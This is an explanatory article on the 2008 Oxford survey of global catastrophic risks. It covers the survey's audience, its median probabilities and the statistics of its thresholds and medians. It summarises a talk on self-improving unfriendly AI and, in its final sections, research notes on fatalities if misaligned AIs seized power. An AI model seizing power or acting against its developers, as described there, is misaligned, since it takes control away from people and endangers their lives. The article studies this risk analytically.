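# The 2008 Oxford Survey of Global Catastrophic Risks and Its Estimates of Deaths from Superintelligent AI

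## The 2008 conference and its audience

A global catastrophic risk, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact, is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, up to and including extinction. In July 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford filled in an informal survey about eight such risks. They gave their best guess at the chance that each would kill a million people, kill a billion people, or end the human species before 2100. One of the eight was superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans across most intellectual tasks. The median answers for it were 10%, 5% and 5%, respectively. The results appeared in a five-page report, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

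The survey's estimates came from a single conference held over a long weekend. The estimates are hard to interpret without knowing who was there and what they heard.

### The institute and its conference

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, hosted the conference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study big-picture questions about the future of civilisation. According to its closing statement, its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and it closed on 16 April 2024 after years of friction with the university's Faculty of Philosophy.

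The Future of Humanity Institute was very small in 2008. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving members, counts three salaried researchers besides the director in those early years. Their first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. Members had long discussed the danger from AI, but Sandberg says it was not yet a core part of their academic research. It became one after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

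The conference ran from Thursday 17 to Sunday 20 July 2008 at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Its website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, listed two aims: to raise academic interest in a neglected area, and to let people who studied separate dangers discuss the problems of method they shared. Hughes (2008), a speaker, writes in the photo diary *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* that Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Cirkovic organised the meeting to bring together some of the contributors to a volume they had just edited. The book launch took place over wine on the first evening.

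Ronald Bailey, science correspondent for the American magazine *Reason*, reported on the whole event and disclosed that the institute had paid for his trip. In his *Reason* article "Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?", he relayed Bostrom's view that this might be the first conference to cover the full range of global catastrophic risks.

### What counted as a global catastrophe

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) did not count a disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, as a global catastrophe. They did count one that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes it. They deliberately left the definition vague between those points and saw no need for a precise cut-off. The geographer Seth Baum, in *Review of: Global Catastrophic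 Risks*, published in the journal Risk Analysis, took the upper figures as the working definition, roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damages, or more.

The survey's lowest threshold was one million deaths, which falls between the 10,000 that the book's editors said was too few for a global catastrophe and the 10 million they said was enough. The 10% answer for AI is therefore not quite an estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe in the book's sense.

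Events that killed more than 10 million people are not rare in history. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, among many others. They put extinction in a special class, as an existential risk, which they define as one that threatens to extinguish intelligent life that originated on Earth or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. They argue that precautions against such disasters have to come first, because nobody recovers from one to learn from it. The survey's top question was narrower and covered only human extinction, so it excluded a permanent worldwide tyranny that left most people alive, which the book would count as an existential disaster.

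### Who spoke, and about what

The programme had 21 talks, including the opening lecture by Sir Crispin Tickell, who had advised several British prime ministers on climate change. Much of it concerned dangers with a long scientific literature. David Morrison and William Napier spoke on asteroids and comets, and Arnon Dar on supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. John Oxford drew lessons from the 1918 influenza pandemic. Ali Nouri discussed engineered pathogens, Joseph Cirincione spoke on nuclear war, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman covered nuclear terrorism. Dave Frame asked whether climate change could threaten human existence, and noted that such speculation lay well outside established science.

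Other speakers discussed hypothetical technology. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix described molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products atom by atom, and warned that it could set off a fast arms race. Several talks covered how people reason about such subjects. James Hughes, for example, described habits of thought that end-of-the-world beliefs encourage, including fatalism and excessive pessimism.

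According to the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg pointed out in a talk that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound, which bears directly on any survey of this kind. Suppose a physicist calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment destroys the world, but arguments of that type contain a serious mistake one time in a thousand. The chance of a mistake is then far larger than the calculated probability, which is therefore a poor guide to the real danger.

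Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the only one of the 21 talks on AI. He spoke on Sunday morning, after a Friday talk about how to think rationally about the end of the world. The Oxford Martin School's web page on the event, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), lists topics from supernovae to insurance but omits AI. Bostrom named some of the biggest risks in the opening remarks, and Bailey recorded nuclear war, biotech plagues and nanotechnology arms races as his examples.

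Superintelligence had only one slot on the programme, but it seems to have been more prominent in the participants' conversations. *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (Sandberg, 2008), a summary written four days after the conference closed, lists the top existential concerns as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody had yet thought of. Sandberg worked for the host, however, and may have paid most attention to colleagues.

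### The people who received the survey

Sandberg and Bostrom circulated the form among "participants", a term that covers more than the two dozen or so speakers named in the programme. Anyone else could attend by registering in advance through a public link on the conference website. David Wood, a manager at the phone-software company Symbian whose job was to spot disruptive trends early, told readers of his June 2008 blog post *Technology and the risks of global catastrophe* (Wood, 2008) that registration would close in about a week. On the last day of the conference, he published a post with the same title as Yudkowsky's Friday talk. Bailey described the audience on the first evening as "small, and rather dapper".

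The respondents may have included astronomers, arms-control specialists, philosophers, people from insurance, and interested members of the public. Sandberg and Bostrom's report does not separate the speakers' answers from everyone else's, or the AI answers of people who had studied AI from those of people who had not, so it would be wrong to call the results the opinion of AI experts. Even "expert opinion" is a doubtful label for any single row of the table, since a comet specialist who answered the AI question, for example, was not an expert on AI.

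### What the audience heard about AI

The University of Oxford later put seven of the talks online, but its page listing them, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008* (2008), does not include Yudkowsky's talk on AI. The printed abstract is brief and general. The fullest account is Bailey's last dispatch for Reason, *The End of Humanity*, which is a sceptical journalist's summary rather than a transcript.

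According to Bailey, Yudkowsky began with a diagram of all possible minds, in which human minds were one small dot. Two AIs could differ far more than humans differ from chimpanzees. An AI might also run a million times faster than a brain, and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It could read and rewrite its own source code, and each improvement would help it make the next. Yudkowsky called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it unavoidable, because nobody can control the spread of the computers it would need.

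Yudkowsky then described what set this danger apart. An unfriendly AI would kill everyone without a final battle, and nobody could hide from it. Humanity would have only one chance to build a "friendly" AI, one whose goals were safe for people, and could not learn from failure. Bailey quotes him as saying, "Failure kills you immediately." Success, on the other hand, would put a vast intelligence to work on all the other risks. Yudkowsky mainly recommended more mathematical research on friendly AI, which Bailey thought "somewhat self-serving" because Yudkowsky's institute did that research.

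An AI disaster of this sort has few possible outcomes between a small death toll and extinction. Bailey's summary doesn't describe an AI that kills two million people and is then switched off. Anyone who relied only on the talk would have had reason to give nearly the same probability to a million deaths as to extinction.

Bailey reports that Cirincione told the audience a war using most of the American and Russian nuclear arsenals would immediately kill 105 to 230 million people in the United States and 28 to 56 million in Russia, and that global temperatures would then fall sharply. Ackerman cited one expert's estimate of a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. According to Bailey, the presenters acknowledged that self-improving AI and nanotechnology could cause human extinction, but that nuclear war and nuclear terrorism could not.

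The claim is well supported for nuclear terrorism but less so for nuclear war. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell and colleagues, 2008) reports that Potter, at a follow-on workshop on 21 July, called it implausible in the near term that terrorists could threaten the extinction of mankind by nuclear means. But Cirincione's abstract described the world's missile arsenals as a shrinking but still deadly "threat to the survival of mankind", and Sandberg's summary noted that new simulations of nuclear winter, in which famine caused most of the deaths, had made people at the conference more worried about nuclear war.

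The sources do not show whether respondents answered the survey before or after hearing the talks, so the talks may not explain why they put extinction by AI well above extinction by nuclear war, at 5% against 1%. Sandberg and Bostrom give no day for the survey, and the Future of Humanity Institute states on its website only that it took place during the conference. Yudkowsky's AI talk began at 10.25 on the final morning, and the event closed at three that afternoon. Anyone who handed in the form on the Friday or Saturday had not heard the talk, though they could have read Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the new book or met the argument elsewhere.

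### How to read a probability survey

Some catastrophic risks can be estimated better from data than by asking a conference audience. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often large asteroids will hit Earth by counting craters and tracking asteroids. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that many other risks lack comparable data. They knew of no rigorous way to assign a probability even to a serious biological terrorist attack in the coming decade, and they expected analysis of such risks to rely heavily on analogy and subjective judgement. Superintelligent AI is an extreme case because it had no track record in 2008.

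The remaining method is elicitation, any procedure that gets people to state their beliefs as probabilities. The Oxford survey did this by asking delegates for their best guess at the chance that AI kills a billion people before 2100. More careful forms existed at the time, such as the Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Baum thought the lack of expert elicitation and Delphi was the most glaring gap in the book's coverage of methods, and the workshop of 21 July urged governments to use Delphi and prediction markets when they assess catastrophic risks. The Oxford survey was much more casual, and Sandberg warned in his blog post that merely asking people for likelihoods invites bias.

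The survey's headline figures are medians. Each one is the middle answer when all the answers to a question are put in order. If five people say 1%, 2%, 10%, 30% and 90%, the median is 10%. The average is about 27%, because the one very high answer pulls it up. If the highest answer were 40% instead of 90%, the average would fall to about 17%, but the median would still be 10%.

A threshold is the minimum harm that counts for a question. With a threshold of at least one billion dead, a war that kills 900 million people does not count. Each question also covers a set period, called its horizon, which here ran from 2008 to 2100. Sandberg stressed that the horizon matters a great deal, because a giant meteor is very unlikely to strike in a given year but almost certain to strike eventually if nobody stops it.

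Because the survey's thresholds are worded as "at least", each answer is an exceedance probability, the chance that harm reaches or passes the threshold. The median answer of 60% for a natural pandemic that kills at least a million people, for example, also covers pandemics that kill a billion. A consistent respondent's probability therefore cannot increase as the threshold rises, since any disaster that causes human extinction also kills at least a billion people.

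## What the survey asked and what participants answered

Participants gave up to 25 probabilities for the period before 2100: three for each of the eight sources of disaster (one per threshold) and one for the overall risk of extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom then invited them to name other risks they thought significant and to say what they would recommend to policymakers.

Sandberg and Bostrom write in their first paragraph that the guesses concerned disasters "before 2100", and they repeat the date in the last row of their table. Even so, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 claims about such risks, noted beside the 2008 figures that no time frame was given. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, thinks the note is wrong. An earlier working paper by two of the three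 reviewers, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), had recorded the AI figure as a forecast for the years before 2100.

The medians below appear in the order in which Sandberg and Bostrom printed them. They left out blank answers.

| Source of disaster | Deaths counted | One million or more | One billion or more | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
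| Molecular nanotech weapons | Number killed | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | Total | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wars of all kinds, civil wars included | Total | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemics | Single biggest event | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | Total | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotech accidents | Single biggest event | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics | Single biggest event | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
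| Nuclear terrorism | Total | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause, before 2100 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 19% |

The table lists the risks from the highest extinction figure to the lowest, with AI second. An appendix shows each answer as a grey dot, with a bar at the median.

### What each row counts

The rows for AI, wars, nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism count the total deaths from each cause over the whole period. The row for nanotech weapons seems to do the same, though its label, unlike theirs, lacks the word "total". The rows for pandemics and nanotech accidents count only the deaths from the single biggest event.

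The difference in wording matters most at the lowest threshold, one million deaths, and almost disappears at extinction. Two engineered pandemics that kill 600,000 people each do not reach one million, because the question covers only a single pandemic. Deaths from nuclear wars and from AI are added together, so two wars with those death tolls would reach it, as would ten AI disasters that kill 100,000 people each. AI can therefore reach the threshold slightly more easily than a pandemic can.

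The row for all wars includes every civil war over nine decades, so the 98% chance of at least one million deaths is unsurprising. The 30% chance that wars kill a billion people is much more surprising. The figure for nuclear wars alone was 10%, which suggests that many respondents expected other weapons to cause deaths on that scale.

One million deaths is also a low threshold for nuclear war. Cirincione's abstract for the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference gave an estimate of 31 million casualties for a war between India and Pakistan. The 30% answer is therefore close to an estimate of the chance of any nuclear war that reaches cities. A billion deaths would probably require a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Scientists still disagree about how severe that would be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one team's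 estimate of more than two billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States, but it also cites another team's prediction of less soot and a milder outcome. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether people who starve after a nuclear war were "killed in" it.

The nuclear terrorism row has a similar problem. A single terrorist bomb could not kill a billion people, yet the median respondent put the chance of that many deaths at 1%. Some respondents may have imagined an attack that starts a war between states, but then most of those deaths would also belong in the nuclear war row.

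The line between natural and engineered pandemics is also unclear. Ali Nouri notes in his abstract that scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people, from scratch. If that virus escaped from a laboratory, one respondent might call the outbreak natural because evolution produced the virus, and another might call it engineered because a laboratory made this copy. A biological weapon that does not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, could kill a million people without causing a pandemic, so it has no row unless somebody uses it in a war.

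The two nanotechnology rows refer to molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, which is hypothetical. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a page by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, the technology would make new weapons easier to develop and let a very small manufacturing base produce them quickly and cheaply. Chris Phoenix, one of the two speakers on the subject at Oxford, later told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014) that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month.

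The best-known nanotech accident is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume the Earth's resources. Phoenix did not think it was the main threat, partly because building such machines would serve no practical purpose. GiveWell adds that somebody would have to design them deliberately, which makes "accident" an awkward label. The 2008 respondents also gave nanotech weapons a higher chance of causing extinction (5%) than nanotech accidents (0.5%). *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) reported that the technology still did not exist and might never be feasible.

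### Where deaths caused by AI would count

The AI row covers the "total killed by superintelligent AI". Read literally, this includes only deaths where the AI was superintelligent and did the killing. Many deaths that people might now blame on AI would fail one of these conditions.

The survey's row for superintelligent AI does not cover every death involving AI. If a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus and then releases it, the deaths belong under engineered pandemics, because people did the killing. If an army's targeting software misidentifies a city and starts a war, the deaths belong under wars. If a fault in an AI system of ordinary ability shuts down power grids and a million people die, the survey has no row for them. Deaths from a virus that a superintelligent AI released on its own initiative would fit both the AI and engineered pandemics rows.

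Later writers divide the risks from AI differently. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe. People might use AI to fight more destructive wars, AI might advance fields such as bioscience faster than anyone can understand or govern them, or people might lose control of an AI with superhuman abilities. Only the third clearly belongs in the 2008 survey's AI row. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a later questionnaire for researchers, gave war and deliberate misuse their own categories. Its war scenario covers any war that would not have happened without developments in AI, even if nuclear weapons cause the deaths. A participant at Oxford would probably have counted those deaths under nuclear war.

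The survey asked about superintelligent AI, so its figures of 10%, 5% and 5% may cover a narrower danger than a modern question about "deaths caused by AI". It is unclear how much narrower, because Sandberg and Bostrom did not define "superintelligent AI" in their report and respondents may have read the term loosely.

The figures also combine how likely participants thought it was that someone would build a superintelligent AI before 2100 with how likely they thought such an AI was to cause extinction. Participants did not give the first probability separately, so the same answer could reflect very different views. Someone who saw a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance that it would then cause extinction would answer 5%, and so would someone who put those chances at 10% and 50%.

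### How AI ranked among the eight sources

Participants put the chance of superintelligent AI killing at least one million people at 10%, the second lowest of the eight estimates for that death toll. Only the estimate for nanotech accidents was lower, at 5%. The estimate for nuclear terrorism was higher, at 15%.

AI ties with natural pandemics for fifth place at one billion deaths and with nanotech weapons for first place at extinction. It climbs the ranking because its median only halves between the first column and the last, from 10% to 5%, while every other source's median falls by a much larger proportion.

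The median estimates made a natural pandemic six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI a hundred times as likely as a natural pandemic to cause human extinction. The risks that participants rated most likely therefore depended on the death toll. War and natural pandemics ranked highest for a million deaths, war by a wide margin for a billion, and AI and nanotech weapons for extinction.

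AI's place at the top also depends on how the organisers divided their list. They asked about nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents separately. A single question about nanotechnology might well have produced an extinction median above 5%, which would have put AI second. AI led war by only one percentage point.

### Does the 19% total add up?

The median answer for the overall risk of extinction was 19%. An obvious check is to compare it with the eight separate extinction medians, which add up to 17.58%:

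5 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 17.58

Simple addition counts some futures twice, namely those in which two of the causes would each have been enough to end the species. If the causes are independent, the better method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

That leaves a 16.4% chance of extinction. Both results are fairly close to 19%, so the answers look coherent.

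However, almost any overall answer would have passed this check. For a respondent who gave the median answer in every row, the listed causes would total 17.58% if no extinction could fall under two rows at once. If the rows overlapped as much as possible, so that every extinction on the list also involved superintelligent AI, the total would be only 5%. The respondent could then add any amount for unlisted causes, so any overall answer of 5% or more would be consistent.

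The rows overlap a good deal. Every nuclear war is also a war, so the nuclear row adds nothing new, and the sum without it is 16.58%. Deaths from an army's use of nanotech weapons would also count in two rows. Yet the extinction figure is 5% for nanotech weapons and only 4% for all wars. Anyone who gave both answers must have thought that these weapons could end the species outside a war. Phoenix and Treder had suggested one way this might happen. According to Bailey's report for Reason, they warned that individuals with access to nanofactories could wield great destructive power.

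One extinction may also have several causes. Beard and colleagues observe that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to limit the harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. If an engineered virus then killed the survivors, the same extinction would count under the survey's categories for wars, nuclear wars and engineered pandemics.

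Medians also do not add up the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three people each see a 12% risk of extinction, but each expects it from a different cause and gives the other two causes no chance. The median for each cause is then zero, because two of the three people answered zero. The median total is still 12%, even though each person's answers are consistent and the medians for the separate causes sum to zero.

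For the same reasons, dividing 5 by 19 does not show that AI made up about a quarter of the danger. Aird calculates that 19% over 92 years equals a constant risk of about 0.23% a year, but participants may have placed most of the danger in the later decades. Sandberg's summary of the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, described the leading extinction risks as low at the time and likely to grow.

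### The risks that respondents added

A respondent who gave the median answer to every question, including 19% for the total, would have to assign at least 1.42 percentage points to causes outside the list. Natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes are probably too rare to account for that much. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that used the long survival of the human genus to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from such causes at less than 1 in 870,000, which comes to at most about 0.01% over 92 years. Baum has objected that the estimate ignores the weaknesses of modern civilisation, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred for natural hazards to account for the 1.42 points.

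Sandberg and Bostrom had not meant the list to include all the biggest risks, and they report what respondents added. Several people named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, and ecological crises or shortages of resources. Several also wrote in "other risks", some of them specified and some unknowable. The remaining suggestions were more varied:

- asteroid and comet impacts
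- electromagnetic pulses
- genocide and other mass killing by governments
- physics experiments
- contamination brought back by space probes
- high-tech attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems
- bad crisis management
- a decline in quality assurance

The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) included talks on asteroids, comets and climate change, but the survey had no row for any of them. Michelangelo Mangano also spoke about fears over new high-energy physics experiments. Sandberg later wrote that nobody took physics disasters seriously, though at least one respondent evidently thought them worth listing.

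Not all of the additions would raise the 19%. A dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive does not cause extinction, though totalitarianism has its own chapter in the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, and Treder told the audience that nanotechnology could lead to a world dictatorship. Mass killing by governments matters more at the lower thresholds. Bostrom and Cirkovic include the Nazi genocides and Stalinist totalitarianism among past catastrophes with more than 10 million deaths, and the survey has no row for such killings outside a war.

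Unknowable threats are the hardest to assess. Sandberg argued for taking them seriously based on the apparent absence of alien civilisations. If disasters destroyed those civilisations, he reasoned, the disasters must be very large and hard to predict, even for a civilisation that suspects they exist. But there may be no aliens for some other reason, such as life being extremely rare.

### What respondents advised

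Several respondents recommended nuclear disarmament, or at least reducing arsenals to a level that could not cause an existential catastrophe. They also wanted smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and weapons that were harder to launch by accident. Respondents showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. One proposal was for global laws and enforcement, and another was for an international body to study catastrophic risks, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the Future of Humanity Institute's report on a workshop held the day after the conference, similarly called for an international process to assess catastrophic risks from new biotechnologies and identify regulations that could reduce them.

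Other respondents favoured measures that would help in many kinds of disaster, such as early detection systems, more resilient societies and refuges. Sandberg supported refuges in principle but thought they would be politically difficult, because people would see their costs but, most of the time, no benefit.

Respondents disagreed about how to handle AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human thinking. Some proposed that governments avoid funding these technologies. Others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop them first, understand the risks and use the results against other catastrophic dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people took each side.

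Well-known people held both positions, or similar ones, at the time. Bailey recalls in the article that Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had gone further than a funding ban by proposing that humanity agree never to build an AI. Yudkowsky shared the hope that a safe AI could reduce other risks, but told the audience that neither money nor regulations offered an easy solution.

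## What the AI figures imply about the size of a disaster

The median answer for superintelligent AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction. These equal medians don't show that participants expected any AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone else too, although that would follow from one person's answers if they were both 5%.

### The three answers as one person's beliefs

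Imagine one participant who answered 10%, 5% and 5%, and whose beliefs were coherent, meaning that they obeyed the rules of probability. The three questions form a severity ladder, a set of questions that asks for the chance of reaching each of several rising thresholds. Every answer on the ladder includes all the worse outcomes, so the difference between two neighbouring answers is the chance that the final toll lands between those thresholds. For AI before 2100, this participant believes in:

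- a 5% chance of a toll of at least a million but less than a billion (10 − 5)
- no chance of a toll of a billion or more with some people left alive (5 − 5)
- a 5% chance of extinction

The other 90% covers every future in which superintelligent AI kills fewer than a million people, including futures in which nobody builds it.

Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of a smaller death toll gives a conditional probability, the chance of extinction if AI kills at least that many people. The participant's answers imply a 50% chance of extinction if AI kills at least a million people (5 ÷ 10) and a 100% chance if it kills at least a billion (5 ÷ 5).

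Division also cancels out the unknown chance that anyone builds superintelligent AI by 2100. If the participant puts that chance at 50%, the answers imply that such an AI, once built, has a 20% chance of killing a million people and a 10% chance of causing extinction. If the participant puts it at 20%, those figures rise to 50% and 25%. Either way, extinction is half as likely as a million deaths. The participant must put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10% or higher, because the AI has to be built before it can kill a million people.

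The same arithmetic works for the other seven sources in Sandberg and Bostrom's table:

| Source of disaster | A million to a billion dead | A billion or more dead, with survivors | Chance of a billion dead, given a million | Chance of extinction, given a billion dead | Chance of extinction, given a million dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Nanotech weapons | 15% | 5% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
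| Nanotech accidents | 4% | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 20% | 8% | 33% | 20% | 7% |
| Wars of all kinds | 68% | 26% | 31% | 13% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 20% | 9% | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 14% | 0.97% | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Natural pandemics | 55% | 4.95% | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |

The survey's figures imply that an AI disaster that kills at least a million people has a 50% chance of killing at least a billion, compared with 40% for nanotech weapons and about a third for engineered pandemics and nuclear wars. The gap is much larger for the chance that a disaster that kills a billion people goes on to cause extinction, which is 100% for AI, 50% for both kinds of nanotech disaster and 10% for nuclear war. For every risk except AI, some disasters that kill a billion people would stop short of extinction, including 99% of natural pandemics on that scale.

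### Why a group's medians do not work this way

Subtracting or dividing medians is as unreliable as adding them, because the person in the middle may change from one question to the next. Here are five invented respondents and their answers about AI:

| Respondent | A billion or more dead | Extinction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Ben | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| Cara | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
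| Dev | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Eve | 20% | 6% | 14 points |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% | 3 points |
| **Mean** | 7.8% | 3.6% | 4.2 points |

Both medians are 5%, as in the real survey, so subtracting one from the other implies no chance of a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves survivors. But four of the five people give such a disaster some chance, and Eve puts it at 14%. Dividing the medians is also misleading, because it implies that extinction is certain once a billion people are dead. The five people's own figures for that are 50%, 25%, 100%, 62.5% and 30%, with a median of 50%.

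Unlike medians, means can be subtracted reliably. If the same people answer both questions, the average difference between their answers equals the difference between the averages, here 7.8 − 3.6 = 4.2 points. If Sandberg and Bostrom had also printed means, readers could have calculated how much probability the average respondent gave to a disaster that killed a billion people but left survivors.

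A row of medians can arguably be treated as a forecast in its own right. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes combining experts' forecasts by taking the median probability at each fixed value of the quantity being forecast, as the survey's AI row does at three death tolls. The paper shows that this method is better calibrated than averaging when the experts are independent and well calibrated themselves, meaning that things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. On this view, 10%, 5% and 5% form a single combined forecast and can be subtracted from one another. But that forecast may not resemble any typical participant's. The Oxford respondents were also hardly independent, since they had come to the same conference and many had probably heard the same talks, and nobody can yet check their calibration on events up to 2100.

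### What equal medians do prove

If the same people answered both questions, and all of them were coherent, then at least one person gave a billion deaths and extinction the same probability. This can be proved by counting. With an odd number of respondents, 2k + 1, the median is the answer in position k + 1 when the answers are put in order.

1. The median for a billion deaths is 5%, so at least k + 1 people answered 5% or less to that question.
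2. The median for extinction is 5%, so at least k + 1 people answered 5% or more to that question.
3. Together these make at least 2k + 2 places for only 2k + 1 people, so somebody must appear in both groups.
4. That person answered at most 5% for a billion deaths and at least 5% for extinction. A coherent person cannot think extinction more likely than a billion deaths, so both answers must be exactly 5%.

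The conclusion also holds if the number of respondents was even, in which case the median is the average of the two middle answers. The person without a gap may then have given a figure other than 5%.

Equal medians guarantee only that at least one respondent gave the same probability for a billion deaths and for extinction. For example, if 101 people respond, fifty could answer 4% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction, fifty could answer 20% and 6%, and one could answer 5% and 5%. Both medians would be 5%, even though 100 of the 101 people think a billion-death AI disaster might leave survivors.

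Even this guarantee fails if some people skipped a question. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that some of the blanks they excluded might have meant zero. Suppose five people answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 12% for a billion deaths. The first two think extinction from AI is impossible and leave that question blank, while the others answer 4%, 5% and 9%. Both medians are again 5%, even though all five people consider a billion deaths more likely than extinction. If the two blanks had counted as zeros, the extinction median would have been 4%.

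Skipped questions are a familiar problem in combining forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* notes that even simple averaging requires every expert to give coherent answers to every question, which real experts may not do. The individual answers could show whether this affected the Oxford survey's results, but readers cannot tell from the published plots which estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction came from the same person.

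### Whether a smaller AI disaster would come first

The survey's questions were about total deaths by 2100, so the answers do not show the order in which those deaths would occur. A future in which AI causes human extinction could also include a disaster twenty years earlier in which AI killed two million people.

For the coherent participant who answered 10%, 5% and 5%, the chance that AI kills at least a million people and humanity then survives, at least long enough to notice and respond, is between 5% and 10%. It is at least 5% because in 5% of futures AI kills at least a million people but never causes extinction. It reaches 10% if every extinction by AI follows an earlier disaster of that size. The survival period has to be long enough for a response because even the most sudden extinction would pass a million deaths before everyone died.

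Two people could therefore give identical answers but disagree about whether a smaller disaster would be a warning of extinction. One might think that an AI able to end the species would do so at the first attempt, and so take a disaster with two million dead as evidence that extinction would not follow. The other might think that a smaller disaster would always come before extinction. After a survivable disaster with a million dead, this person would see a 50% chance of extinction later in the century, because they expect such a disaster in 10% of futures and extinction in half of those.

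The group's medians support a much weaker statement about survivable disasters. If everyone answered both questions coherently, the same kind of counting shows that at least one respondent rated extinction at least five percentage points less likely than a million deaths. That respondent therefore saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill a million people without causing human extinction.

### Why the top two medians might be equal

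The simplest explanation is that many respondents thought a hostile superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Reason reported Yudkowsky's claim that people would have nowhere to hide, and anyone who accepted it had no reason to give a lower figure for extinction than for a billion deaths.

Not everyone who takes the danger seriously accepts that claim. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs, ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power, about half of all living people would die on average and extinction would be about 25% likely. Greenblatt stresses that the subject is very speculative.

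Greenblatt thinks the largest source of extinction risk is industrial expansion. AIs building at enormous speed might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for materials, killing people as a by-product. But keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a very faint wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough to save them. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least this faint a motive, because of their own preferences or because someone else with power, such as an alien civilisation, would trade for human survival. After allowing for ways this could fail, such as fierce competition between AIs, Greenblatt puts the chance that the motive exists and is enough at about 70%.

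The disagreement is largely about whether AIs would care even a little about humans. One reader who commented on the notes found the reasoning sensible but put the chance at no more than 10 to 15%. On that estimate, a takeover would usually end in extinction.

Greenblatt's figures rule out giving the same probability to a billion deaths and to extinction. Greenblatt expects that takeovers humanity survives would kill about 35% of people on average. In a world of eight billion, a billion deaths is one person in eight. Let p be the share of survivable takeovers that kill at least one person in eight. The average toll is highest if those takeovers kill nearly everybody and the rest kill just under one in eight, which gives p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 35%, p must be at least about 26%.

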